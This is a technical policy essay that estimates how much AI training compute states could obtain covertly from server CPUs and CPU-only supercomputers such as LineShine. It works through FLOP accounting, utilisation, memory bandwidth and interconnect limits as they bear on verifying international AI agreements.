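# CPUs, FPGAs, older accelerators and national supercomputers as covert AI training compute

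## How training compute is counted, and why the type of chip matters

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The largest models have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Training on that scale occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, which is why several proposals for an international agreement on AI would have inspectors track the chips. Covert compute is hardware that a party to such an agreement uses for prohibited training without the verifier's knowledge.

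AI accelerators are data-centre chips designed mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2022. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verifiers to label certain chips as AI chips and exclude the others, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their scheme to "thousands of AI chips for multiple months". But states own a great deal of other hardware, including server processors, scientific supercomputers, older accelerators, gaming cards, reconfigurable chips and Bitcoin miners. Estimating what a state could train on this hardware, if a treaty tracked only AI accelerators, requires a way to convert a stock of chips into FLOP and a rough estimate of how far a real training run falls short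 of the figure on a chip's data sheet.

### From a training run to a number of operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. In the forward pass of training, the computer takes a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and multiplies it through those matrices to predict each next token. The backward pass then calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the prediction error. A short update rule, the optimiser, uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters. A large run repeats this cycle with new batches hundreds of thousands of times or more. No single chip can hold a big model or process the text in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results during each pass and combine their gradients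 before each update.

Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and that makes it easy to count. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes gradients for the intermediate values as well as for the parameters. That adds 4 FLOP, and the total is 6:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

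Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, applies this rule to models that use all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters act on each token, and only those active parameters count. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

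The other route starts from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set the two methods side by side, and the second one is this:

compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

The peak rate is what one chip could reach in theory, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Utilisation is the fraction of that peak which the chip sustains during the actual run; Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed training. To compare different chips it helps to convert them into H100-equivalents, each one an amount of hardware with the peak 16-bit rate of a single H100, about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Suppose a state has 10,000 H100-equivalents and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

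10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 s) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

So this stock of chips would pay for the 300-billion-parameter model above, in one quarter of a year.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, since the hardware formula usually involves a guess at utilisation. An outsider estimating what hidden hardware could do has to use the hardware formula, because nobody has declared a model whose operations could be counted. Of the formula's four terms, the peak rate is public for most commercial chips. For training time, Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that runs longer than about nine months are sub-optimal, though a state whose rivals have all stopped training might well accept a longer one. In nine months the same 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of chips is for inspectors and intelligence services to establish. The type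 of chip matters most for the fourth term, utilisation, but an estimate also depends on which peak rate is used.

### Precision

A chip has several peak rates, one for each number format. Scientific simulation mostly uses 64 bits per number (FP64), because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precise arithmetic, and developers train them mostly in 16 bits (FP16 or BF16) or 8 bits (FP8). BF16 covers a wider range of values than FP16 but is less precise. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, and its multiplier takes less space on the chip, so designers can fit in more multipliers.

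The larger jump came from matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia gave its ordinary cores hardware support for FP16 in 2016; before that, AI programs had to emulate 16-bit arithmetic in software. In 2017 the company added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. Each first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle. That takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, while an ordinary core does one per cycle. Since then, the 16-bit rate of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has grown faster than their rates in other formats. Over the whole period the paper covers, from the mid-2000s to 2025, the 16-bit rate doubled every 1.43 years, compared with every 2.05 to 3.79 years for FP64. An H100 peaks at about 67 trillion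 FLOP/s in FP64, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit figure.

Mixing up the formats can therefore spoil an estimate on its own. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100, Nvidia's 2017 accelerator. Its developers did not report the precision or whether they used the matrix units, and those omissions alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in any format, so a 32-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, but a chip without 16-bit units performs far fewer operations per second. Integer formats such as INT8 work well for running a finished model but are less suited to training, because gradients vary enormously in size and whole numbers on a fixed scale represent them badly. A chip with a high INT8 rating but weak performance in other formats may be poor at training.

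### Memory and interconnect

Ordinary mixed-precision training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter. The 16-bit parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a 32-bit master copy takes 4, and the optimiser's two running averages take 8. The master copy is needed because small updates would otherwise be lost to rounding. The 300-billion-parameter model therefore needs 4.8 terabytes before it processes any data, which would fill the memory of 60 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. With 16-gigabyte chips, the same model would have to be split across 300 of them, and each further split adds traffic between chips.

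Memory speed also matters. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, so at 2 bytes per number a chip performs at most n/3 operations for each byte it moves. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second and must perform about 300 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy, which requires matrices about 900 numbers wide. A chip with the same peak arithmetic rate but a tenth of the memory speed would need matrices about 9,000 numbers wide, and its arithmetic units would be idle part of the time on anything smaller. This is why accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, while gaming cards use cheaper, slower GDDR memory.

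Memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, doubling only every 3.3 to 3.4 years according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. So although an old accelerator is slower than a new one at everything, its memory may be faster relative to its arithmetic. The V100, for example, can do only about 140 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

Then there is the interconnect, the network that links chips and servers so that they can train one model together. Take the same model on 10,000 H100-equivalents, arranged as 78 copies that each occupy 128 chips. With 16 million tokens per batch, the arithmetic for one update takes about 7 seconds. Before the update the copies must average their gradients, and with the usual method every chip sends about 9 gigabytes. Over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, common in AI data centres, that takes 0.2 seconds. Over 10-gigabit Ethernet it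 takes 7.5 seconds, and if the arithmetic has to stop meanwhile, utilisation drops from 40% to 20%. At 1 gigabit per second the exchange lasts 75 seconds and utilisation is below 4%. The chips and their peak rate are the same in all three cases. (The traffic inside each copy is heavier still, which is why developers keep a copy on chips with very fast links between them.)

Scher and Thiergart propose using this weakness for verification. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal links but a connection to the outside that can carry the text a finished model produces and is too narrow for training gradients. They acknowledge that distributed training methods are improving and may let many separate sites act as one, which would make this restriction less effective. A slow network is a large obstacle to covert training today, but software that exchanges gradients less often, or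 compresses them, would make the figures above less severe.

A count of H100-equivalents reflects only peak 16-bit performance, so it leaves all of this out. Two stocks of hardware with the same count can differ severalfold in how much training they can do.

### Why supercomputer scores do not settle the matter

Published performance figures for supercomputers depend on the number format used in the test, so putting them straight into the formula can mislead. High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the test behind the TOP500 ranking, measures how fast a machine solves one very large system of linear equations in FP64. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. A newer test, HPL-MxP (short for "mixed precision"), sets a similar problem but lets the machine do most of the work in a shorter format. A few rounds of correction, which take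 little computation, then bring the rough answer up to 64-bit accuracy.

An HPL score measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. For a machine built from H100s, the score understates the 16-bit rate by a factor of ten or more. The gap is much narrower for a machine whose processors have no 16-bit matrix units, because halving the length of the numbers typically just doubles the rate. The factor for converting an HPL score into a training rate therefore depends on the machine's chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the five highest-ranked supercomputers as of June 2025 all used GPUs, but many lower-ranked machines do not.

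HPL-MxP comes closer to measuring training performance because it uses the matrix units, but it still overstates how fast a machine would train a model. Operators choose the largest matrix that fits in memory, so the chips reuse each number far more often than they could when training a neural network. The interconnect carries blocks of the matrix, whereas training involves averaging billions of gradients across chips every few seconds. A benchmark run also ends within hours, while a training run has to continue for weeks through hardware failures and restarts. For an estimate of covert training, an HPL-MxP score is best treated as a rough upper limit on training speed.

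### The size of frontier runs

Frontier training runs produce the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days.

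Developers mostly do not disclose how much compute they use for training. Where a developer gives too few details, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark performance. This method overstates the compute of any developer that trains more efficiently than the developers of the models used for comparison, and something like this seems to have happened with Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal training data in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported.

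His colleague Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 on its own could therefore miss capable models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026); since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, added that the figure includes the training that follows the main run, and called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He is right that 10^26 has not been shown to be enough for the very best model of 2026, but it is a reasonable estimate for a model close to the best, which is probably what a state breaking a treaty would want.

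The table converts these yardsticks into hardware at 40% utilisation. Its last two rows are limits from treaty proposals.

| Training compute | Yardstick | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Largest known run (Grok 4) | 4 years | 162,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 292 days | 32,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Threshold that Anthropic recommends | 29 days | 3,250 |
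| 10^24 FLOP | Proposed treaty limit | 3 days | 325 |
| 10^22 FLOP | Stricter proposed limit | 42 minutes | 3 |

For weaker chips, the figures in the last column rise in proportion. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take 3.25 million chips with a hundredth of the H100's 16-bit peak, assuming 40% utilisation, which that many chips would almost certainly not sustain.

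## Training on ordinary server processors

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs the operating system, databases and websites on a server. Intel and AMD together ship about 30 million server CPUs a year. Until recently, a typical one had about a fiftieth of an H100's peak 16-bit performance. In 2023 Intel began shipping server CPUs with matrix units, which raised the figure to about a seventh. These chips sustain much less than their peak, partly because their memory is slow, and the networks between ordinary servers cause further losses.

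### Why a CPU is slow at matrix arithmetic

A CPU has to run any program quickly, including programs that constantly branch and jump around in memory. Designers therefore use most of the chip's area for caches (small, fast memories for recently used data) and for circuits that predict and reorder instructions, which leaves little room for multipliers. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (Domke, Vatai and colleagues, 2020) compares 16-bit peak rates per square millimetre of chip. IBM's Power10, an early server CPU with matrix units, reached 27 billion FLOP/s per square millimetre. Nvidia's V100 reached 153 billion despite using an older manufacturing process, and its successor, the A100, reached 378 billion.

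CPUs also have slower memory. They use standard DDR modules on the motherboard, which are cheap and hold a lot of data. Intel's Xeon 8580, a 60-core server chip from late 2023, can read about 0.36 terabytes per second from them, roughly a ninth of what an H100 reads from its HBM.

Matrix units help with CPUs' shortage of arithmetic capacity. A simple (scalar) unit fetches a new pair of numbers for each multiply-add. A vector unit applies one instruction to a whole row of pairs, so it might fetch two rows of 16 numbers and do 16 multiply-adds. A matrix unit multiplies every number in one short row by every number in another, so two rows of 4 numbers are enough for 16 multiply-adds. Matrix units therefore move much less data inside the chip, so each operation also takes less power (Moreira 2025, *Why (and how) matrix processing?*).

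The saving depends on multiplying a matrix by another matrix. When a chatbot writes an answer for a single user, the chip multiplies matrices by one vector at a time and does only about two operations for each number it loads, so memory speed limits performance. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so it is much better suited to matrix units. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that on Intel CPUs running already trained models, matrix units improved performance by 1–4% at small batch sizes and by hundreds of percent at large ones.

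### How AMX and SME work

Intel calls its matrix units Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). Each core has its own unit, with eight storage areas called tiles. A tile holds 1 kilobyte in up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, enough for 16 × 32 numbers in BF16. Fixstars, a software company, describes the sequence of instructions for multiplying matrices. The program first sets the dimensions of the tiles, then loads a block of each input matrix from memory into a tile. A single instruction multiplies the two blocks and adds the product to a third tile, which holds a 16 × 16 block of results in 32-bit precision to limit rounding errors. The program repeats the loading and multiplication along the rows and columns of the full matrices, then writes the result tile back to memory.

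One such instruction does 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 multiply-adds, or 16,384 FLOP. It takes 16 clock cycles, so a core performs 1,024 FLOP per cycle. Intel's older AVX-512 vector instructions perform about 128 per cycle in BF16. Intel lists BF16 for training and inference (running a finished model) and INT8 for inference only. Its 2024 generation, Granite Rapids, added FP16.

Arm, whose designs many cloud providers use for their own server chips, has a counterpart to AMX called the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). An SME instruction takes its inputs from vector registers and accumulates the results in a separate square array. With 512-bit vectors in BF16, one instruction does 1,024 operations, as many as AMX averages per cycle. *CUTEv2* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a peak of 4 trillion INT8 operations per second for the performance core of Apple's M4 laptop chip, which has SME. That is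 close to the 4.6 trillion of a Xeon 8580 core. Most Arm chips in cloud servers still have only vector units.

Arm's design also allows several cores to share one matrix unit. xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) argues that this is better than Intel's approach of giving each core its own, because programs rarely keep many matrix units busy at once. Training is an exception because every core would be multiplying matrices all the time, so a unit per core is worth its space.

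### Peak and measured speed

The peak rate of a CPU follows from three numbers:

peak = cores × clock rate × operations per core per cycle

Ye and colleagues report that the Xeon 8580 runs AMX at 2.3 GHz within its power limit. With 60 cores each performing 1,024 operations per cycle, that gives about 141 trillion FLOP/s. *CoX-MoE* (2026) reports 144 trillion FLOP/s with AMX for the previous generation, Sapphire Rapids, and 18 trillion with vector instructions. The table assumes that the larger Xeon 6980P runs AMX at its base clock rate.

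| Chip | Cores and clock | Operations per core per cycle | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Power limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8580, vector units only | 60 at 2.3 GHz | 128 | 18 | 0.02 | 350 W |
| Xeon 8580 with AMX | 60 at 2.3 GHz | 1,024 | 141 | 0.14 | 350 W |
| Xeon 6980P with AMX | 128 at 2.0 GHz | 1,024 | 262 | 0.26 | 500 W |
| H100 | – | – | 990 | 1 | 700 W |

Judged by peak specifications, the newest CPUs don't look bad. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's B300, a top GPU of 2025, with leading Intel and AMD processors of the same year. The B300 draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power and costs almost five times as much. Its peak 16-bit throughput is about nine times that of Intel's Xeon 6980P, so at peak rates the Xeon would provide more than half as much arithmetic per dollar.

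Measured speeds are much lower. *DualPace* (2026), which describes a system for running language models on a GPU and a CPU together, cites tests that reached 20 trillion FLOP/s on Sapphire Rapids and 40 trillion on Granite Rapids. Those were up to 4.5 and 9 times the speed of AVX-512, which implies about 4.4 trillion for vector instructions. Set against the peaks of the large chips above, the AMX results correspond to a utilisation of about 15%. (If the tests used chips with fewer cores, the true utilisation was higher.)

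The main difficulty is keeping the matrix units supplied with data. With eight tiles, a program can keep four blocks of results in place and load two blocks from each input matrix. Those four loads bring in 4 kilobytes and allow four multiplications, which take 64 cycles, so each core needs 64 bytes per cycle. For 60 cores at 2.3 GHz, that is 8.8 terabytes per second, about 25 times what the memory can deliver. The caches have to supply the rest, so the software must reuse each number many times before going back to memory.

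Some of the work also isn't matrix multiplication. Moreira puts matrix arithmetic at more than 95% of the computation in a language model. If that arithmetic takes 95% of the time on vector units, making it eight times faster makes the whole program only about six times faster. Ye and colleagues found that AMX loses more time by alternating between matrix and vector work. They simulated their own matrix unit, which has similar peak speed and memory bandwidth but can multiply matrices while the vector unit does other steps. It ran a small Llama model 2.3 times as fast as the Xeon 8580, and about a third of the gain came from this overlap.

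All of these measurements come from running models, not training them. Published results for training large language models on ordinary CPUs are scarce, and recent work mostly tries to avoid the heavy computation. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Without GPUs* (2025), for example, adapts Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to new tasks on a CPU. It uses a small neural network and existing adapters, which are small add-on matrices, to generate new adapters that would usually be trained directly. Across 502 datasets, the best version closed more than half of the gap between the unadapted model and one fine-tuned on a GPU. The method is useful to someone with a laptop, but the result is little evidence of how well CPUs can train a model from scratch.

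Training estimates therefore have to rely on inference figures. The backward pass consists of the same kind of matrix multiplication as the forward pass, so for a single server it seems reasonable to assume that each CPU sustains 20 trillion FLOP/s with AMX matrix units and 4.4 trillion without them. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts and sustains about 396 trillion FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Matching that throughput would take 20 CPUs with AMX, drawing up to 7 kilowatts, or 90 CPUs without it, drawing over 31 kilowatts.

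GPU clusters don't always reach 40% utilisation either. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of 18.7% for further training of a 4-billion-parameter model on H100s. The CPU's disadvantage against a run like that is about half what it would be against one at 40%.

### How many servers there are

Intel and AMD shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm Jon Peddie Research, up from 7.83 million in the second quarter and 6.59 million a year earlier. Wccftech's *Global Client CPU Shipments Were Up 2.7% In Q4 2025* gives growth of 6.5% for the last quarter of 2025, which puts that quarter's shipments at about 7 million. If shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were similar, the twelve-month total is about 30 million.

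The market figures also allow a rough estimate of how many server CPUs have AMX. According to TechRadar's *CPU shipments fall as consumers pay the cost for price rises*, Mercury Research put AMD's share of server processors in the second quarter of 2026 at 34.5%, or 46.4% counting only the main server lines, AMD's EPYC and Intel's Xeon SP. Together, these shares imply that Xeon SP chips made up about 40% of all units, and that the rest of Intel's sales were smaller processors, such as those for networking and storage equipment. The Xeon SP line has AMX, but some models on sale lack it, so 40%, or 12 million CPUs a year, is an upper limit.

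If servers stay in use for about five years, more than 100 million of these CPUs are running worldwide. Perhaps 30 million of them have AMX. At 20 trillion FLOP/s each, all 30 million together would just about match the Colossus 2 data centre running at 40% utilisation.

No single owner has close to that many. For illustration, a cloud provider with 2% of the world's server CPUs would own over 2 million, and a large country with 10% would have over 10 million within its borders, though companies would own most of those. Therefore 200,000 CPUs, enough for 100,000 two-socket servers, is not an extravagant assumption. It is about 0.2% of the installed base, or two to three days of worldwide shipments.

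Matrix units will probably become more common. AMD's current server chips have none, but AMD and Intel have agreed on a shared set of matrix instructions called ACE, which HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* links to AMD's future Zen 7 cores. According to xpu.pub, ACE should bring only a modest speed-up, because programs have to move the results out of the tiles one row at a time. ACE should add about 3% to chip area, compared with 12% for AMX. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a chip with up to 256 AMX cores and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. If each core ran at 2 GHz with today's 1,024 operations per cycle, a server with two of these chips would have about the same 16-bit peak as one H100.

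A state that designs its own processors could add matrix units too. Ye and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a matrix unit design and added it to four open-source CPU designs. Each integration took between three days and three weeks. A version comparable to the AMX unit in a Xeon 8580 core takes up 0.53 square millimetres on a 14-nanometre process, which is about a decade behind the leading edge.

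### 100,000 servers for 90 days

Suppose a state sets aside 100,000 two-socket servers for a quarter of a year. If the CPUs have AMX and match the Xeon 8580, their combined peak is 28,500 H100-equivalents. At the measured rate they would perform

200,000 × (2 × 10^13 FLOP/s) × (7.78 × 10^6 s) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is as much as 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would do in the same time, and enough to train the 300-billion-parameter model from the previous section. Without matrix units, the same number of servers would perform about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP that *Apertus* (2025) estimates was used to train its 70-billion-parameter model on GPUs. The paper also estimates that 4,096 Nvidia Grace Hopper modules can complete that training in about 90 days.

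Ordinary servers have enough memory for training. Servers with 512 gigabytes are common, and 16 of them could hold the 4.8 terabytes needed to train the 300-billion-parameter model, with room for intermediate results. At 16 servers per copy, the fleet would hold 6,250 copies of the model.

The network is a much bigger obstacle. Each server stores a sixteenth of the model, so it has 37.5 gigabytes of gradients and must send about 75 gigabytes to average them with those of the other copies. This takes 6 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, which is common in newer data centres, 24 seconds at 25 gigabits and 60 seconds at 10. With 16 million tokens per batch, the arithmetic for one update takes 7 seconds with AMX and 33 seconds without. The table shows the result for 90 days if the servers cannot calculate and exchange gradients at the same time.

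| Network link per server | With matrix units | Without matrix units |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 gigabits per second | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 25 gigabits per second | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10 gigabits per second | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

On a slow network, most of the benefit of AMX disappears because the faster servers spend more of their time waiting. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Dividing 16 million tokens among 6,250 copies leaves 2,560 tokens for each, often less than one training document. The 16 servers in a group would have to work on the same short text and exchange intermediate results at every layer, which could roughly double the traffic. Larger batches or less frequent gradient exchange would help, but the model would learn somewhat less per token. Breakdowns also matter, since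 the fleet would lose a server every 26 minutes if each one failed once in five years.

Every figure in the table is below the 10^26 FLOP that bounds most of the 2026 Claude models, and every one is above the proposed treaty limit of 10^24. Before network losses, about 3,200 servers with AMX, or 15,000 without, could reach that limit in 90 days. Ordinary servers are therefore a poor substitute for a frontier cluster but a real problem for a strict treaty. (Purpose-built CPUs, such as the LX2 in the LineShine supercomputer, need a separate estimate.)

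The electricity would be expensive but not hard to obtain. At 350 watts each, the CPUs alone would draw 70 megawatts and use about 150 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. The GPU modules that trained Apertus used about 5 gigawatt-hours, so the same training without matrix units would take about 30 times as much energy. With memory, fans and cooling, the fleet might draw 100 megawatts or more. But data centres that already house 100,000 servers have most of that supply, and the visible change would be servers running at full load day and night.

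The work these servers would otherwise do is harder to replace. Jon Peddie Research reports that demand for server CPUs still exceeds supply. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November that cloud providers had added significant CPU capacity for AI agents. Over 90 days the fleet would provide 216 million server-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per server-hour, the lost revenue would be about $430 million. Customers would also notice if a provider withdrew that much capacity at once.

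A state could avoid this by using servers that their owners are about to retire. But Intel servers from before 2023 have no AMX. Two common generations, Cascade Lake and Ice Lake, also lack BF16 vector instructions, according to WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations*. Servers from those two generations would have to train in 32-bit arithmetic, at half the vector rate per core or less.

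## Supercomputers built only from CPUs

A few countries have built supercomputers entirely from purpose-built CPUs. The best of these CPUs have HBM, and a fast interconnect links the nodes (the individual computers in the machine), so these supercomputers avoid the two main weaknesses of a fleet of ordinary servers. The largest is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China. Its peak 16-bit rate equals that of about 11,000 H100s. The fastest published 16-bit training run on it reached a seventh of that peak, which is what 3,900 H100s would sustain at 40% utilisation.

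LineShine entered the TOP500 ranking in first place in June 2026. It scored 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on HPL, the 64-bit benchmark, about 80% of its theoretical peak (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the top ten systems.

### The LX2 processor

Each LineShine node has two LX2 processors. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, notes that the manufacturer and manufacturing process are not public. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* reports that the analyst Jon Peddie calls the LX2 a Huawei chip, but the computing centre has not confirmed this.

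An LX2 has 304 Arm cores running at 1.55 GHz, each with its own SME matrix unit. Its published 16-bit peak implies that a core performs 512 operations per clock cycle, half as many as an Intel core with AMX:

304 cores × (1.55 × 10^9 cycles/s) × 512 ≈ 2.41 × 10^14 FLOP/s

The LX2's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 241 trillion FLOP/s, about a quarter of an H100's, and the chip draws 690 watts. This is unremarkable, since Intel's Xeon 6980P, which anyone can buy for an ordinary server, has a slightly higher peak and a 500-watt limit. The LX2 is much better at 64-bit arithmetic, its designers' main priority, where its 60 trillion FLOP/s nearly match an H100.

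The LX2 also differs greatly from a server chip in its memory. It has 32 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, which is more than an H100's and roughly eleven times that of a Xeon 8580's DDR modules. The LX2 needs to perform only about 60 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy, compared with 300 for an H100. In theory, matrices about 180 numbers wide are large enough for that.

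In practice the HBM is small, and a program that leaves its data in the wrong place loses nearly all the benefit of it. There are eight 4-gigabyte stacks, each next to one cluster of 38 cores. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, measured 450 gigabytes per second when cores read from their own stack. The rate fell to 230 for another stack on the same die (the LX2 package contains two dies), 170 for the other die and 45 for the other processor in the node. Most of a model has to stay in the 256 gigabytes of DDR attached to each processor, where local reads reached only 125 gigabytes per second.

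### Network and power

The full LineShine machine has 45,360 processors in 22,680 nodes, with a combined 16-bit peak of 10.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Its interconnect, LingQi, gives each node 1.6 terabits per second. *CerebroSim* (2026), which covers a brain-simulation project that ran on the machine, describes network interfaces inside the processor package that read both kinds of memory directly. LineShine has about eight times as much network bandwidth per FLOP/s of peak performance as an AI data centre that gives each H100 a 400-gigabit link.

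The 300-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections shows how much this helps. With 16 nodes per copy and the same batch size as before, averaging the gradients takes 0.4 seconds at full speed. The arithmetic for one update would take about 19 seconds at the training rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, so the exchange would add only about 2%. (This is the minimum time for one kind of traffic. The training runs below lost more.)

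LineShine uses a lot of electricity for its performance. It drew 42.2 megawatts during the HPL run, and the processors alone account for about 31 megawatts of that at their rated power. H100s with the same 16-bit peak would draw less than 8 megawatts, not counting the rest of their servers.

### The Earth-observation run

On HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, LineShine scored 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 72% of its 16-bit peak. It ranked fourth, behind three accelerator machines that it beats in 64-bit arithmetic. The result shows that its matrix units can stay busy on very large matrices, but keeping them busy during training is harder.

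Zhang and colleagues trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model that reconstructs satellite images from heavily compressed data. The model is a transformer, the same broad type of neural network as a language model, and the team used the BF16 number format, so most of the work is the kind of matrix arithmetic that a language model needs. On 20,480 nodes, the run sustained 1.54 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 15.7% of those nodes' peak. The rate during the forward and backward passes alone was 2.16 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so communication and data loading took a little under 30% of the time, despite the fast network. Zhang and colleagues blame communication software that nobody had tuned for training on CPUs.

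Most of the shortfall arises inside the node. The full machine kept 76% of the speed per node that the team measured at the smallest scale, which implies that even a few nodes reached only about 21% of their peak. The team got that far only after a lot of work on the software. With the vendor's standard matrix library, one training step of the 6-billion-parameter model took 51 seconds on a single node. Putting the right data in HBM cut this to 26 seconds, new matrix routines cut it to under 8, and better communication and scheduling cut it to 5. Before these changes, utilisation must have been around 2%, the same as the paper lists for an earlier training run on 16,384 of the CPUs used in Japan's Fugaku supercomputer.

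The final rate works out to about 38 trillion FLOP/s per processor, close to the 40 trillion that others measured on Intel's Granite Rapids server chips running finished models. This single comparison gives some support to the previous section's assumption that CPUs can train models roughly as fast as they run them.

The result is a less certain guide to language models for two reasons. The team timed only 20 steps and averaged the last ten, so the figure excludes failures and restarts. It also used batches of 252 million tokens, about 16 times the size assumed above. Batches this large keep every node busy between exchanges, but the model learns somewhat less per token. Zhang and colleagues report that the full machine reached a given error level in 50 steps, while four nodes had not reached it after 5,000. But if each node processed the same amount of data per step, those 5,000 steps covered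 only about as much data as one step on the full machine. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that such large batches use data efficiently.

### MatRIS-MoE, on LineShine and on CNIS

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a higher utilisation with a different type of model in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*. Their model, MatRIS-MoE, predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, so that chemists can simulate materials without repeating slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The largest version has 11.5 billion parameters, of which 2.9 billion are active at a time. It trained on 20,480 LineShine nodes at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s in FP32, 24% of the machine's FP32 peak.

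That percentage does not apply directly to language models. The force on an atom is the rate at which energy changes as the atom moves, so a model that predicts forces has to calculate a derivative to make its prediction. Training then differentiates the error in that prediction, which means taking a derivative of a derivative. Each training step has four phases instead of the usual forward and backward pass, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that this doubles both the computation and the memory needed. The model also needs 32-bit numbers to keep its forces accurate enough for stable simulations. Its input is a graph of atoms and the links between neighbouring atoms, which varies in size and shape between materials and is much less regular than text, so the processor spends time gathering data from scattered places in memory.

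Those last difficulties suggest that a language model should do better than 24%. But switching to 16-bit numbers doubles the peak rate without a matching reduction in delays such as scheduling and waiting for other nodes. Zhou and colleagues also reserved some processor cores for communication and used 32 of every 38 for calculation, which left 16% of the matrix units idle from the start. The 15.7% in the Earth-observation run suggests that these losses matter at least as much as the advantages of regular data.

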